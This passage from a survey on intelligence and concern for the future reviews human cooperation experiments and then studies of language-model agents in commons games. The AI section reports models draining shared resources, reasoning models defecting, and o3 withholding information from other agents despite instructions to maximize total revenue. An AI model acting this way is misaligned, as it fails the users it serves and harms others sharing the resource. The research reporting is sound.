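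A rating of risk is a prediction, so this survey measured something closer to foresight than to concern. A person could rate the risk at 10 and do nothing about it, or care deeply about later generations and rate it at 3 because they doubted the forecasts. Both kinds of definition count foresight towards intelligence. But the most skilled people in the two groups were further apart than the least skilled, so greater skill can't have gone with more accurate ratings in both groups.

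Kahan and colleagues suggest that skilled people were using their skills to keep their beliefs in line with their friends' beliefs. One person's opinion has almost no effect on the climate, but it can have a large effect on their friendships. An oil refinery worker in Oklahoma City who worries about climate change may lose friends, and so may an English professor in Boston who calls it a hoax. People who are good with evidence are better at finding support for what their friends believe and at explaining away evidence against it. This is another shared-resource dilemma, in which each person gains by fitting in but everyone suffers if the public gets the risk wrong. Under a goal-directed definition, a refinery worker who reasons this way to keep friends may be acting intelligently.

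Kahan and colleagues called this explanation provisional and asked for experiments. In 2017, Caitlin Drummond and Baruch Fischhoff reported the same pattern in other American data. People with more education and scientific knowledge were more politically divided on climate change, though there was little such division over genetically modified food or nanotechnology. In 2021, Ben Tappin, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand challenged the explanation. They argued that earlier experiments had not separated loyalty to a political group from what people already believed. When they allowed for existing beliefs, they found no evidence that cleverer people were more swayed by group loyalty. Instead, cleverer people relied more on their existing beliefs when they judged new evidence. This can be sensible, since a surprising claim needs better evidence, but it can also make clever people slower to correct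 a mistaken belief.

### Finnish men and a car tax

People's purchases are better evidence of concern than their survey answers. Finland has unusually useful records for this, because Finnish men take a standard test of mental ability when they begin military service, at around the age of 20. *Effect of intelligence on consumers' responsiveness to a pro‐environmental tax* (Aspara, Luo and Dhar, 2017) compared men's scores with 140,000 car acquisitions from before and after the government introduced a tax favouring cars with lower carbon dioxide emissions.

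After the tax, emissions from newly acquired cars fell more among men with higher mental ability scores. Part of this effect came through income and part was direct. The effect was about as large as those of income and other demographic differences, and it was stronger for numerical ability than for verbal or spatial ability.

This is the clearest case of higher scores going with less pollution, but the tax also made the cleaner choice cheaper. Men who cared about the climate could have bought cleaner cars before the government changed the price. The larger effect of numerical ability also suggests that the men were working out what they would save. *Human Frictions in the Transmission of Economic Policy* supports this reading. It uses the same military test and finds that Finnish men with higher scores respond more strongly to economic policies in general, even when the researchers compare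 similar households.

If high scorers were also the quickest to buy dirtier cars when a tax made them cheaper, money would be the better explanation. Something a little like this may already have happened. Aalto University's *Market impact of CO2-based car taxation in Finland drastic* reports that a Finnish tax based on carbon dioxide, probably the same one, increased local air pollution because it favoured diesel cars. Diesel engines emit less carbon dioxide than comparable petrol engines but more of the pollutants that harm people nearby. A buyer who responded cleverly to the tax could therefore save money and help the climate while making the air in Helsinki worse. Israel avoided this by basing its tax on several pollutants.

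It seems that mental ability can help the environment when rules reward the right behaviour. This is useful for designing a tax, and it fits a goal-directed definition of intelligence well. It gives little support to the idea that cleverer people choose cleaner cars out of concern.

### Income, education and emissions

People with higher intelligence test scores tend to earn more, and people who earn more tend to have larger homes and take more flights. Suppose income has a correlation of 0.3 with test scores and 0.7 with emissions. If test scores were related to emissions only through income, the correlation between them would be 0.3 × 0.7, or 0.21. People with higher scores would then pollute more on average, although they might care about the future as much as everyone else, or somewhat more.

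Whether to adjust for income depends on the question. A test of whether clever people care more about the future should compare people with similar incomes, since a poor person may emit little only because flights are expensive. But if the question is whether ability leads to more pollution, researchers shouldn't remove the effect of income entirely, because ability may lead to better-paid jobs and therefore more flights. Adjusting for education raises the same problem, with the added complication that schooling can itself raise test scores.

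Concern is also a poor guide to a person's total emissions. In a German survey of about 1,000 people, published in 2018, Stephanie Moser and Silke Kleinhückelkotten found that people who saw themselves as environmentally minded did more things they thought of as green, but their overall energy use and carbon footprints depended more on income than on this self-image. For example, a driver who covers 15,000 km a year and switches to a car that emits 30 grams less carbon dioxide per kilometre saves 450 kg a year, but taking one return flight from London to New York more than cancels that saving.

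Researchers may reach different conclusions about a group depending on whether they measure attitudes or emissions, because people who care more about the environment may also do more damage to it. This is important for Sternberg's definition of intelligence, some versions of which judge behaviour by its results. Under those versions, a wealthy scientist who worries about the climate but flies to climate conferences could do badly despite that concern.

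Comparing countries would make these problems worse. Rich countries tend to have higher test scores, better schools and higher emissions per person, so it would be very hard to tell what causes what. The national IQ averages are also poor data. In the best-known collection, which Richard Lynn and Tatu Vanhanen published in 2002, 104 of the 185 figures were guesses based on other countries' scores, and many of the rest came from small or unrepresentative samples.

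### A test of adaptive intelligence

Weak correlations between IQ and concern for the future wouldn't surprise Sternberg, who thinks psychologists need a different intelligence test. *Criterion-Referenced Assessment of Intelligence as Adaptation to the Environment* (Sternberg, Chowkase and colleagues, 2022) describes what such a test might look like.

IQ tests are norm-referenced, which means they compare people with each other. A criterion-referenced test, such as a driving test, compares each person with a fixed standard, so if every learner driver improves, more pass.

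Sternberg and colleagues want a fixed standard because someone can pollute less than their neighbours and still pollute a great deal. If nine factory owners dump all their waste in a lake and the tenth dumps half, the tenth ranks best, but the fish may die anyway. This is a good argument for judging pollution by a fixed standard, but it is less clearly an argument about intelligence, since choosing between a fixed standard and a ranking doesn't settle what a test should measure. Sternberg and colleagues themselves note that psychologists can often score the same test either way.

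They propose that each problem on the test should meet four conditions:

- The United Nations or a similar body has identified it as a major world problem.
- It affects the future of humanity as a whole.
- Any reasonably well-informed person would know something about it.
- It has several possible solutions, which differ in merit and risk.

To find topics, Sternberg and colleagues took 40 priorities from United Nations lists and searched for related keywords on the websites of six American newspapers, a policy magazine and an academic archive. The five topics with the broadest agreement were health, children, food, water and population. Keyword counts are a crude guide to importance, because newspapers also mention food in recipes and restaurant reviews. Climate change didn't reach the top five, though the sample problem is about it. They acknowledge that their choice of outlets may favour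 the concerns of richer countries.

In the sample problem, people must say what the world most needs to do now about climate change and why, defend their position, and answer competing arguments. One good answer recommends solar panels, bicycles, better insulation, washing clothes in cold water and working from home one day a week. Expert judges would rate answers for creativity, analysis, practicality and wisdom.

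The sample answer says that people can't wait for governments and must act themselves. Baron, who thinks individuals will make only limited sacrifices, might recommend a carbon tax instead. A fair judge could give both answers high marks. A skilful answer from someone who thinks the danger is exaggerated would be harder to judge. The instructions invite people to argue for their own position, but the judges have to score the answer by how well it would reduce climate change. Since Kahan and colleagues found able people on both sides, a low mark could reflect a disagreement with the judges as easily as a lack of ability.

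A test-taker's answers can also differ from their behaviour, as when someone recommends cycling but drives home. Sternberg and colleagues come closer to testing behaviour when they discuss the lowest acceptable standard, which might be any deliberate effort to save resources, such as walking short distances. But such a standard would depend on a person's circumstances, because a nurse who finishes work at midnight may have a good reason to drive.

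In 2022, no fully developed test of adaptive intelligence existed, though Sternberg and colleagues were working on some. Their article contained no new data, so it couldn't show how scores would relate to the general factor, g. Because they describe adaptive intelligence as a subset of wisdom, the best hint comes from research on wisdom. Their problems resemble those of the Berlin paradigm, where scores had a correlation of 0.22 with intelligence. The correlation for a complete test of adaptive intelligence might well be higher, since judges would also give marks for analysis and people would need to write clearly.

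A single total would therefore be hard to interpret. Suppose the total correlated at 0.6 with g, but the wisdom rating correlated at only 0.1. The total would make ability and concern look closely related, even though most of the overlap came from the marks for analysis. Reporting the four ratings separately would avoid this.

Researchers will also need to check such a test against what people do. They could see whether, among people with similar incomes, it predicts how much electricity they use or whether they buy a cleaner car when it costs more. If the wisdom rating predicted these choices and IQ didn't, that would be good evidence that the test measures concern for the future. If neither did, people who score high on the test might only be good at writing about what others should do.

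## Experiments on cooperation and shared resources

People's choices with real money can show more about their concern for others than what they write. In experiments where partners can repay each other, people with higher reasoning scores tend to cooperate more. When the benefits go to people who can't repay them, the outcome seems to depend more on the players' concern for others and on the rules, though few of these experiments have also measured reasoning ability.

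### Players grouped by reasoning score

In *Intelligence, Personality and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions* (Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos, 2016), students at the University of Warwick took a reasoning test and came back two days later to play a game in pairs. The researchers put higher and lower scorers in separate sessions. They didn't tell the students about this grouping, and hardly any guessed it.

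The game was a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, both players decided at the same time whether to cooperate or defect, and earned points worth money:

| Your points | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **You cooperate** | 48 | 12 |
| **You defect** | 50 | 25 |

As with the ten factory owners on the lake, each player gains by defecting, but both are worse off if both defect. After each round, there was a 75 per cent chance of another with the same partner, so a game lasted four rounds on average. Players then changed partners and started a new game, and this continued for 45 minutes.

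Cooperation was about equally common in both kinds of session during the first five games. It then rose to between 80 and 90 per cent among the higher scorers, but ended at about 40 per cent among the lower scorers.

Proto and colleagues think the main reason is that lower scorers made more errors in following a strategy. A player who defects after both have cooperated gains 2 points at once, but may lose 23 points in every later round if the partner stops cooperating. Defecting at that point is not a good move under any of the strategies they identified in the students' play, and lower scorers did it more often. They compare this error to goal neglect, in which people know a rule but fail to apply it. In an earlier experiment by John Duncan and colleagues, people read out letters from the right of each pair of items and had to switch to the left when a minus sign appeared. Lower scorers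 tended to ignore the sign, even though they could explain the rule.

A second game, the stag hunt, supports this explanation. Two players who hunt the stag together get 48 points each, a player who hunts a hare always gets 25, and a player who hunts the stag alone gets nothing. A player who abandons a successful stag hunt therefore loses points immediately. Both higher and lower scorers soon learned to hunt together and kept doing so. The lower scorers could evidently cooperate, but they had more trouble cooperating when defecting offered a small gain first and a larger loss later.

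Differences in concern probably don't explain the result. Higher and lower scorers were about equally likely to say afterwards that they cooperated because it was right or felt nice. In other sessions, Proto and colleagues grouped students by agreeableness, a personality trait that includes altruism and trust. More agreeable groups cooperated about 10 percentage points more in the first round, but the difference was small by the end.

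Higher scorers also played faster, so they got more practice in 45 minutes. But they still chose more profitable strategies than lower scorers who had completed a similar number of rounds.

### Why repetition matters

A selfish player can have a good reason to cooperate in a repeated game. Suppose you plan to cooperate until your partner defects, and then defect for the rest of the game. The table compares this plan with always defecting, using the points from the experiment.

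| Chance of another round | Your plan | Average total if partner cooperates until betrayed | Average total if partner always defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | Cooperate until betrayed | 192 | 87 |
| 75% | Always defect | 125 | 100 |
| 50% | Cooperate until betrayed | 96 | 37 |
| 50% | Always defect | 75 | 50 |

In the longer game, cooperating gains 67 points with the first kind of partner and loses 13 with the second, so it is the better choice if you expect more than about 16 per cent of partners to be the first kind. In the shorter game, the gain falls to 21 points but the loss is still 13, so the threshold rises to about 38 per cent.

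When Proto and colleagues reduced the chance of another round to 50 per cent, cooperation was low among both higher and lower scorers, except in one session of higher scorers. This is good evidence that the higher scorers weren't simply kinder. They cooperated when it was likely to benefit them, as a goal-directed definition of intelligence would predict, and they punished defectors at least as readily as lower scorers did.

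Lower scorers did better in mixed sessions. When they played only each other, cooperation was about 14 per cent lower and each player earned about 3.5 points less per round. But this benefit may depend on players not knowing each other's scores. In *Intelligence Disclosure and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, Lambrecht, Proto and colleagues found that revealing the scores reduced cooperation, because higher scorers trusted lower-scoring partners less.

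### Games played once

In 2009, Stephen Burks and colleagues found that the cleverest players were not the least generous in a trust game played once with a stranger. They should have been if cleverness only helped people pursue their own gain. In the game, one player chooses how much money to send to another, who then chooses how much to send back. A selfish second player would send nothing back, so a first player who expected this would send nothing either.

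According to Proto and colleagues, people with higher IQ scores sent more when they went first. They may have correctly predicted that they would get more back, since many people return favours. When they went second, they sent back more than others did if the first player had been generous, and less if not. Prediction can't explain this, because the second player has nothing further to gain.

Ability can therefore be associated with fairness even when fairness brings no later reward. But these players were returning a favour, and people alive today have received no favour from those who will be born in 2100.

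### Paying to prevent a shared loss

In the collective-risk game, a group has to prevent a disaster. In *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change*, Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues (2008) gave €40 to each member of six-person groups. Over ten rounds, members could pay into their group's common fund, which had to reach €120, an average of €20 each. If the fund fell short, they had a 90, 50 or 10 per cent chance of losing all the money they had kept, depending on the group.

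If every member of a group paid their share, each would keep €20. If nobody paid, each would keep an average of €4 at the highest risk of disaster, €20 at the middle risk and €36 at the lowest. At the highest risk, where paying was clearly in the group's financial interest, half the groups reached the target. The rest narrowly missed it, because each player would have liked the others to pay. Groups generally failed at the two lower risks, where paying brought the group no financial gain on average.

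Jennifer Jacquet and colleagues varied when the reward came and who would benefit. *Intra- and intergenerational discounting in the climate game* (2013) describes the problem as one in which the present generation pays and later ones gain. Groups again had to raise €120. Those that succeeded earned a further €45 per person, which was paid out the next day, paid out seven weeks later or spent on planting oak trees, depending on the version. According to the Long Now Foundation, which promotes long-term thinking, people were most willing to contribute for money the next day and least willing for trees. UBC Science's *Delayed gratification hurts climate change cooperation* reports that many people contributed at first in the oak-tree version, but no group reached the target.

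The trees make this result harder to interpret. They mainly benefit later generations, but they are also a different kind of reward from cash, and some players may not have thought €45 worth of oaks would do much good. A better comparison would give the same money to strangers in the future.

Reminding people of their legacy may help. In a similar game, Hurlstone, Price and colleagues found that messages about leaving something good behind made people more willing to pay for later generations (*Activating the legacy motive mitigates intergenerational discounting in the climate game*).

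### Leaving something for the next group

Hauser, Rand and colleagues (2014), in *Cooperating with the future*, designed a game in which restraint benefits only later players. Five people share a pool of 100 units, and each can take up to 20. If they take no more than 50 in total, the pool refills for another five people. If they take more, every later group gets nothing. After each group there is an 80 per cent chance of another, so if every group takes 50, the pool serves five groups on average and provides 250 units in total. If the first group takes everything, the total is 100.

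In the version without voting, 68 per cent of people took no more than their fair share of 10 units, and in most groups only a minority took too much. Even so, only 4 of the 18 pools that continued to a second group were still full, and none survived to a fourth.

In another version, each person voted for an amount, and everyone received the median of the five votes. All 20 pools survived until their games ended. The share of people who chose 10 units or fewer rose to 88 per cent, probably because they no longer had to worry that someone else would make their sacrifice pointless.

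A rough calculation can separate the effect of the rule from that of the extra restraint. It assumes that people decide independently, and that without voting, all five must hold back to save the pool, while with voting, three are enough.

| Chance that a group saves the pool | 68% hold back | 88% hold back |
|---|---|---|
| All five must hold back | 15% | 53% |
| Three of five are enough | 81% | 99% |

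The voting rule accounts for most of the difference, raising the chance from 15 to 81 per cent with no change in how many people hold back. Practical Ethics, an Oxford University blog, raises the question of whether voting made people feel more responsible for the future or gave power to those who already did. On these figures, voting mostly gave power to people who already felt responsible.

But the rule works only because most people care about later groups. A selfish voter would choose 20 units, since nobody in the present group gains from saving the pool. If only 30 per cent held back, voting would save the pool about 16 per cent of the time. In an ordinary shared-resource dilemma, by contrast, even selfish people might vote for restraint, because a rule that binds everyone leaves them all better off.

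The vote also has to bind everyone. When only three of the five players had to follow it, the other two could still empty the pool. If the three took 10 units each and the other two took 20 each, the total would be 70. Hauser and colleagues used the players' decisions to simulate 15 groups in a row. They found that 84 per cent of pools lasted when the vote bound everyone, but only 1.5 per cent lasted when it bound three.

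### Deciding alone

People may overuse a shared resource more because they distrust each other than because they are indifferent to later generations. Bayle, Pinçon and colleagues (2026), in *Intragenerational conflict undermines cooperation with the future*, compared generations of one person with generations of three. The pool held 60 units and refilled if a generation took no more than 30. In the first generation, 97.8 per cent of people who decided alone took half or less of what they could, compared with 69.9 per cent of people in groups of three.

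Bayle and colleagues explain this mainly by beliefs, since someone who expects the other two to be greedy may see no point in holding back. They also consider the possibility that people in threes take more and excuse it by telling themselves that the others will save the pool, which someone deciding alone cannot do. Both explanations fit the result, but they have different implications for policy. Reassurance about the others would help people who expect greed, but it might lead people who are making excuses to take even more.

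A personal stake in the future can also increase cooperation. In *Having a stake in the future and perceived population density*, Chang, Kristensen and colleagues (2021) gave some players a 50 per cent chance of inheriting the pool. These players cooperated more with later players, except when the researchers played recordings of people chatting. Chang and colleagues suspect that the voices made the group seem larger, so players felt less likely to benefit.

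In *Intergenerational sustainability is enhanced by taking the perspective of future generations*, each person chose between a larger payment that reduced what later players could earn and a smaller one that didn't. More people chose the smaller payment when they considered the choice from a later generation's point of view. *Inhibition of the right dlPFC by theta burst stimulation* tested whether a brain region linked to self-control affects how much people leave for others. Groups of four took fish from a common stock, and if they took more than 36, the next group lost 80 per cent of its earnings. Inhibiting the region with magnetic stimulation didn't change how much they took. This gives no sign that people needed more self-control to spare the next group, but a single null result can't rule out a role for it.

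### Ability and harm to third parties

None of these games shows whether more intelligent people leave more for later players. Hauser and colleagues excluded anyone who failed a quiz on the rules, nearly half the people who tried, so they couldn't compare people who understood the game with those who didn't.

Deckers, Falk and colleagues (2021) come closer in *Homo Moralis*, though the third party in their study was a mouse. They reanalysed an experiment in which 310 students could either earn money by agreeing to have a healthy mouse killed or save the mouse by giving up the money. The mice were surplus laboratory animals that would otherwise all have died, but the students learned this only afterwards.

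Students who scored one standard deviation higher on fluid intelligence, the ability to reason about new problems, were 8.3 percentage points less likely to have a mouse killed for €10 or less. That corresponds very roughly to a correlation of 0.17, close to the 0.15 correlation between intelligence and wisdom as judged by raters. All the students knew what would happen to the mouse, so the difference seems to reflect concern for the mouse more than foresight. It might also arise because higher scorers needed the €10 less.

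The setting mattered more. Between 43 and 46 per cent of students agreed to the killing of a mouse when they decided alone, compared with between 72 and 76 per cent when they acted as sellers and bargained with buyers. Sellers had ten rounds to agree, which may account for some of the increase. Markets affected students with high fluid intelligence less than they affected others. Deckers and colleagues suggest that these students may have better understood how a market can lead people to act immorally.

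A study of working fishers suggests the opposite. In *Time Preferences and Natural Resource Extraction Behavior*, Javaid, Kulesz and colleagues (2016) invited 240 fishers in Zanzibar to play a fishing game in groups of six. Players kept what they took and shared the benefits of what they left. Those who did better on a memory test, which the researchers used as a rough measure of mental ability, took more. The higher scorers were also more patient when choosing between earlier and later payments.

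In the earlier lake example, a single agent owned the whole stock, and patience protected the fish. In Zanzibar, many people share the fishery, and Javaid and colleagues found that patient fishers invested more in equipment, which can help them catch more. The researchers also suggest that more able fishers were better at predicting what others would do. A memory test covers only part of intelligence, but the result shows that ability and patience don't always lead to restraint.

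Cognitive ability can help a group preserve a shared resource when the group's own future earnings are at risk. In *The importance of cognitive diversity for sustaining the commons*, groups of four harvested tokens that grew back at a rate that later changed suddenly. When growth slowed, groups that scored high on both general intelligence and theory of mind, the ability to work out what others are thinking, were less likely to exhaust the supply. They were protecting their own later harvests, so the result doesn't show whether they would have done the same for people outside the group.

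### Small stakes and short horizons

In the game that Hauser and colleagues designed, players could earn a bonus of up to $1, so holding back cost them about 50 cents. The researchers cite evidence that people behave much the same in several other games when the stakes are ten times higher. But even $10 is a small temptation compared with the raise and promotion the employee got for the polluting process.

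The later generations in these experiments were other participants who arrived soon afterwards and lived in the same kind of world. Real descendants may be richer than we are, or have technology that repairs some of the damage, and people can use either possibility as a reason to take more now. The players also knew exactly how much they could take before the pool ran out, whereas people who fish a real lake may learn the limit only by exceeding it.

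Many of the participants were students. The lower scorers at Warwick had got into a selective university, so many of them probably had higher ability than the average person. The gap between 40 per cent cooperation and 80 or 90 per cent therefore doesn't show how people with much lower scores would play.

Hauser and colleagues compared 128 countries to see whether their voting result held outside the laboratory. More democratic countries scored higher on an index of sustainable energy policy, with a correlation of about 0.6, and the link remained after the researchers adjusted for income, population and several other differences. However, the index also measures how reliable and affordable energy is, so a country can score well partly because its present citizens have cheap electricity.

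## What capable AI systems do to others and to shared resources

Researchers have also put AI systems in charge of simulated fisheries. Unlike a person, the same system can play hundreds of times while researchers change only its instructions, its partners or how long it reasons. Most of these experiments use large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which can play a game described in words. These models have become much more capable within a few years, so they offer a good test of whether greater skill at reaching goals brings more regard for others. But an agent that empties a lake may have either ignored the damage or failed to predict it.

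### Five agents and a lake

Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024) introduced a simulation called GovSim in *Cooperate or Collapse*. Five copies of a language model fish in a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month, they privately choose how much to catch, see what the others took and discuss it. The remaining fish then double, up to the lake's limit, but if less than 5 tons are left, the fishery collapses. The group can therefore catch up to 50 tons a month, or 10 each, indefinitely. In a second version, the models own factories, and each pallet of goods they make pollutes 1 per cent of a shared river. In a third, they graze sheep on a shared pasture.

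Piatti and colleagues tested 15 language models, playing each version five times, and counted the runs in which the resource lasted 12 months.

| Model | Runs that lasted 12 months | Average months survived |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 8 of 15 | 9.3 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 7 of 15 | 6.9 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 6 of 15 | 6.6 |
| Qwen-110B | 3 of 15 | 4.5 |
| GPT-4 | 1 of 15 | 3.9 |
| Eight others, including GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 | None | 1.0 to 1.8 |

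All these models are now old. They seem to have failed mostly through lack of foresight, since emptying the lake was bad for the agents themselves. If five agents catch everything in the first month, they get 20 tons each on average, whereas fishing sustainably for a year would give them 120 tons each. When the models had to choose a catch without a group to consult, none chose a sustainable amount more than 30 per cent of the time. Their scores on these solo problems accounted for 92 per cent of the variation in how long their groups' resources lasted. Greater ability protected the lake in this game, but only because protecting it served each agent's own goal.

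Piatti and colleagues also tested the effect of a question that philosophers use to judge whether an act is right: "What if everybody did that?" They added a sentence to each agent's memory saying that the resource would shrink if everyone took more than a certain amount, and the resource then lasted four months longer on average. The sentence also gave the agents the safe limit, which many models had trouble calculating, so the improvement may not have come from moral reasoning. A clearer experiment would give some agents the limit without mentioning everyone, and ask others the question without giving them the limit.

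Asking what would happen if everybody did the same can also work as pure calculation. *Kant-Q* (2026) describes a program that learns by trial and error and isn't a language model. During learning, all copies of the program try the same catch at the same time, so each copy's result shows what happens when everybody makes that choice. On a simplified version of GovSim's lake, groups of 5 and of 200 settled on 10 tons each a month and never overfished, though each copy's reward was its own catch. The copies used a discount factor of 0.9, as did the agent that took all the fish in the earlier lake example. The results differ because these fish breed much faster. If everyone takes everything at once, each gets 20 tons, while 10 tons a month forever is worth 10 ÷ (1 − 0.9), or 100 tons today.

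### What newer models do

With the right prompting, language models can at least start out fishing sustainably. *Theory of Scene* (2026) describes a method of prompting agents to work out their roles, and whether a resource is shared, before they act. In one example from GovSim's lake, each of the five agents asked for 10 tons in the first month without any of them proposing it. The paper includes one agent's reasoning, in which the stated goal was to get the most from the lake in the long run. A selfish agent could have the same goal.

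But recent models can still fail when the resource grows more slowly. Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Draining the Energy Commons*, gave four copies of a model the job of running households that share an energy reserve. Each household had 7.25 kilowatt-hours (kWh) to spare in the daytime and needed 10 at night, so it was 2.75 short and the group was 11 short. The shared reserve refilled itself like a fish stock:

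energy regained = r × S × (1 − S ÷ K)

S is the energy in the reserve, K is the most it can hold and r sets how fast it grows. The reserve started half full, at 30 kWh out of 60, the level at which it grows fastest. The researchers varied r so that the reserve could regain more or less than the 11 kWh the group needed. The table gives the average shortfall below the half-full level over 24 rounds.

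| Most the reserve could regain in a round | GPT-5.4-mini | Gemini-3.1-flash-lite | Grok-4.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13.75 kWh | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 11 kWh | 0% | 0.5% | 0% |
| 10 kWh | 13% | 24% | 36% |
| 9.17 kWh | 39% | 46% | 58% |

In the hardest version, the reserve effectively ran out in 29 of 30 runs. This could have been avoided if each household had cut its night-time use by about 5 per cent, because the group needed only 1.83 kWh more per round than the reserve could regain at first. Once the reserve fell below half full, it refilled more slowly, so the same withdrawals depleted it faster.

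The instructions told the agents to keep their own power on throughout the game and warned that heavy use could reduce the group's future supply. The agents who drained the reserve suffered for it later. They had to take backup power from the grid, more than 90 per cent of it in the second half of the game. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues calculated that selfish players with a discount factor of 0.95 would have preserved the reserve, while selfish players with a factor of 0.90 would have drained it much as the models did. This comparison doesn't show how the models weighed the future because, as the researchers acknowledge, poor planning, a poor grasp of how the reserve refilled, or a failure to coordinate could each have produced the same result.

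With greater reasoning effort, Gemini's average shortfall fell from 46 to 10 per cent, but GPT's and Grok's did not clearly change. Two of the three models were small, cheap versions of their developers' products, so the strongest models might do better. Under a goal-directed definition, draining the reserve would count as a failure of ability, because the agents' goal was to keep their own power on.

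### Balancing two goals

A model can also understand what it should do and then stop doing it. *From Homeostasis to Resource Sharing* (Pihlakas, 2024) presents a series of simple worlds in which an agent moves around a grid. In one, food grows back more slowly when little is left, and not at all when none is left. In another, the agent needs both food and water, and eating more doesn't make up for being thirsty. A third has gold and silver, and each extra unit of either can be worth less the more of it the agent already has. If the value of each metal were the square root of the amount, for example, 50 of each would be worth about 14 in total, but 100 of one and none of the other would be worth 10.

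*BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) tested two small language models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, on simplified tasks of this kind. The models had mild trouble preserving a renewable resource and much more trouble balancing two goals. A model often acted sensibly for many steps, then started maximizing one goal and neglecting the other, even though it clearly understood both. This resembles the goal neglect that Proto and colleagues suspected in the lower scorers at Warwick.

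Such a failure could be dangerous in a system that runs a factory and has instructions both to make money and to keep the river clean. But the system would be failing to achieve its own goals. If the instructions had not mentioned the river, a system that maximized profit perfectly might do the same damage.

Pihlakas's worlds also test sharing, but an agent earns a cooperation score whenever it lets another agent reach the food or water, so the test can't show whether the agent would share without the points.

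### Reasoning and generosity

Researchers looking for foresight without restraint need a game in which restraint lowers the agent's own score and the agent can see this. Li and Shirado (2025), in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, used several, including a four-player public goods game. Suppose each player has 100 points and may keep them or put them in a common fund, which the researchers double and divide equally. If everyone gives, everyone ends up with 200. A player who keeps the points while the other three give ends up with 250 and leaves the others with 150.

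They compared ordinary language models with reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Each model played once with each set of partners, for 100 trials.

| Developer | Times the ordinary model gave | Times the reasoning model gave |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 96 (GPT-4o) | 20 (o1) |
| Google | 100 (Gemini 2.0 Flash) | 2 (Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking) |
| DeepSeek | 23 (V3) | 0 (R1) |
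| Anthropic | 99 (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) | 93 (the same model with extended thinking) |

Claude hardly changed when it reasoned, so reasoning doesn't have to make a model selfish. Li and Shirado also made GPT-4o reason in steps before it chose, and with 15 steps it gave 33 per cent of the time instead of 96. GPT-4o wrote the steps itself, though, and in one example the last step was to consider uncertainty and ensure self-interest. Some of the drop may therefore have come from the values written into the steps.

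In a version with ten rounds, groups of four GPT-4o agents earned an average of 3,932 points and groups of four o1 agents earned 740. The o1 agents' reasoning hurt groups made up only of o1 agents, but in mixed groups it helped them earn more than their GPT-4o partners by benefiting from those partners' contributions. The agents knew only that future interactions were uncertain, not that the game would last ten rounds. The Warwick students, who knew there was a 75 per cent chance of another round, had a better reason to cooperate.

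Later models still tend to choose the selfish option in some games. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) tested nine models in a prisoner's dilemma played once, and all but GPT-4o, the oldest, defected almost every time. Telling a model that its partner was similar to it could make it cooperate. With the points from the Warwick experiment, a player does better on average by cooperating if its partner makes the same choice more than about 62 per cent of the time. Philosophers dispute whether it is rational to cooperate for this reason, but a player can do so without any concern for its partner. Cooperation based on similarity became much harder to achieve with more than two players.

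*Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026) also found signs that reasoning models respond to the details of a game rather than avoiding cooperation in general. They cooperated almost every time in a "harmony game", where cooperating is the best choice whatever the partner does.

Comparisons between developers provide the strongest evidence that ability and cooperation can vary separately. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) found that leading models had similar strategic skill. Yet Anthropic's four leading models cooperated between 69 and 71.5 per cent of the time, while OpenAI's two newest small models cooperated between 1.5 and 6.3 per cent. For comparison, people cooperate in about 37 per cent of prisoner's dilemmas played once. A model's developer explained more of the variation in cooperation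 and trust than its size, reasoning ability or generation did, so training choices probably matter a great deal.

These percentages shouldn't be treated as fixed traits, though. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 was one of the models that defected almost every time in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* Differences in the games, instructions and exact models may explain the conflicting results.

### Withholding free help

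Selfishness can't easily explain why an agent would refuse to help when it loses nothing by helping. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) put ten copies of a model in a simulated workplace where each task required four pieces of information, many of them held by other agents. Agents lost nothing by sending information and kept a copy of what they sent. The researchers instructed every agent to maximize the system's total revenue.

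The researchers then automated one half of the exchange at a time. In one version, the system made all the requests, so the agents only had to answer them and submit finished work. In the other, the system answered all requests, so the agents only had to ask for what they needed and submit the work. The table gives completed tasks as a share of the number a simple cooperative program completed.

| Model | Normal version | Requests automated | Answers automated |
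|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79% | 99% | 89% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65% | 91% | 80% |
| o3-mini | 50% | 17% | 92% |
| GPT-5-mini | 39% | 19% | 95% |
| o3 | 17% | 15% | 95% |

OpenAI's o3 is more capable than o3-mini but got much less done in the normal version. It did very well when the system answered requests on its behalf, so it evidently could do the work. Yadav and colleagues conclude that models such as o3 withheld information. They found mentions of deliberate withholding in the private reasoning that agents wrote before acting, but caution that such text may justify a choice rather than cause it.

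In the normal version, o3-mini answered about 95 per cent of requests, but when requests were automatic, its group completed only 17 per cent of the possible tasks. A general unwillingness to help wouldn't explain the low completion rate. Perhaps the agents received too many automatic requests to handle them well.

Performance had almost no correlation with general ability across the eight models in the study (0.16), though a fairly strong link could go unnoticed with so few models. Paying agents a small bonus for sharing helped the ones that had withheld information. The agents had already been told to maximize total revenue, so one that withheld information was failing at the goal its users gave it. Under a definition of intelligence based on achieving goals, that agent could count as unintelligent if this was its real goal, but not if training had given it a different one.

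### How much the instructions matter

A short instruction can change how much of a shared resource a model takes. In GovSim, Piatti and colleagues added a newcomer to groups of GPT-4o agents after three months and told it to maximize its own profit without caring about the others. The resource lasted the full year in 5 of 15 runs, compared with 8 of 15 without the newcomer. The newcomer was also GPT-4o, so it had the same ability as the other agents but different instructions about what to care about. In the best runs, the others persuaded it to take less.

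The setting of a game can change how a language model plays, even when the payoffs stay the same. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a 2023 experiment that placed games in settings such as diplomacy or a casual friendship. GPT-3.5 was highly sensitive to the setting, while GPT-4 responded more to the structure of the game. In *SODE* (2026), prompts that emphasised the long term made reasoning models cooperate more steadily with generous partners.

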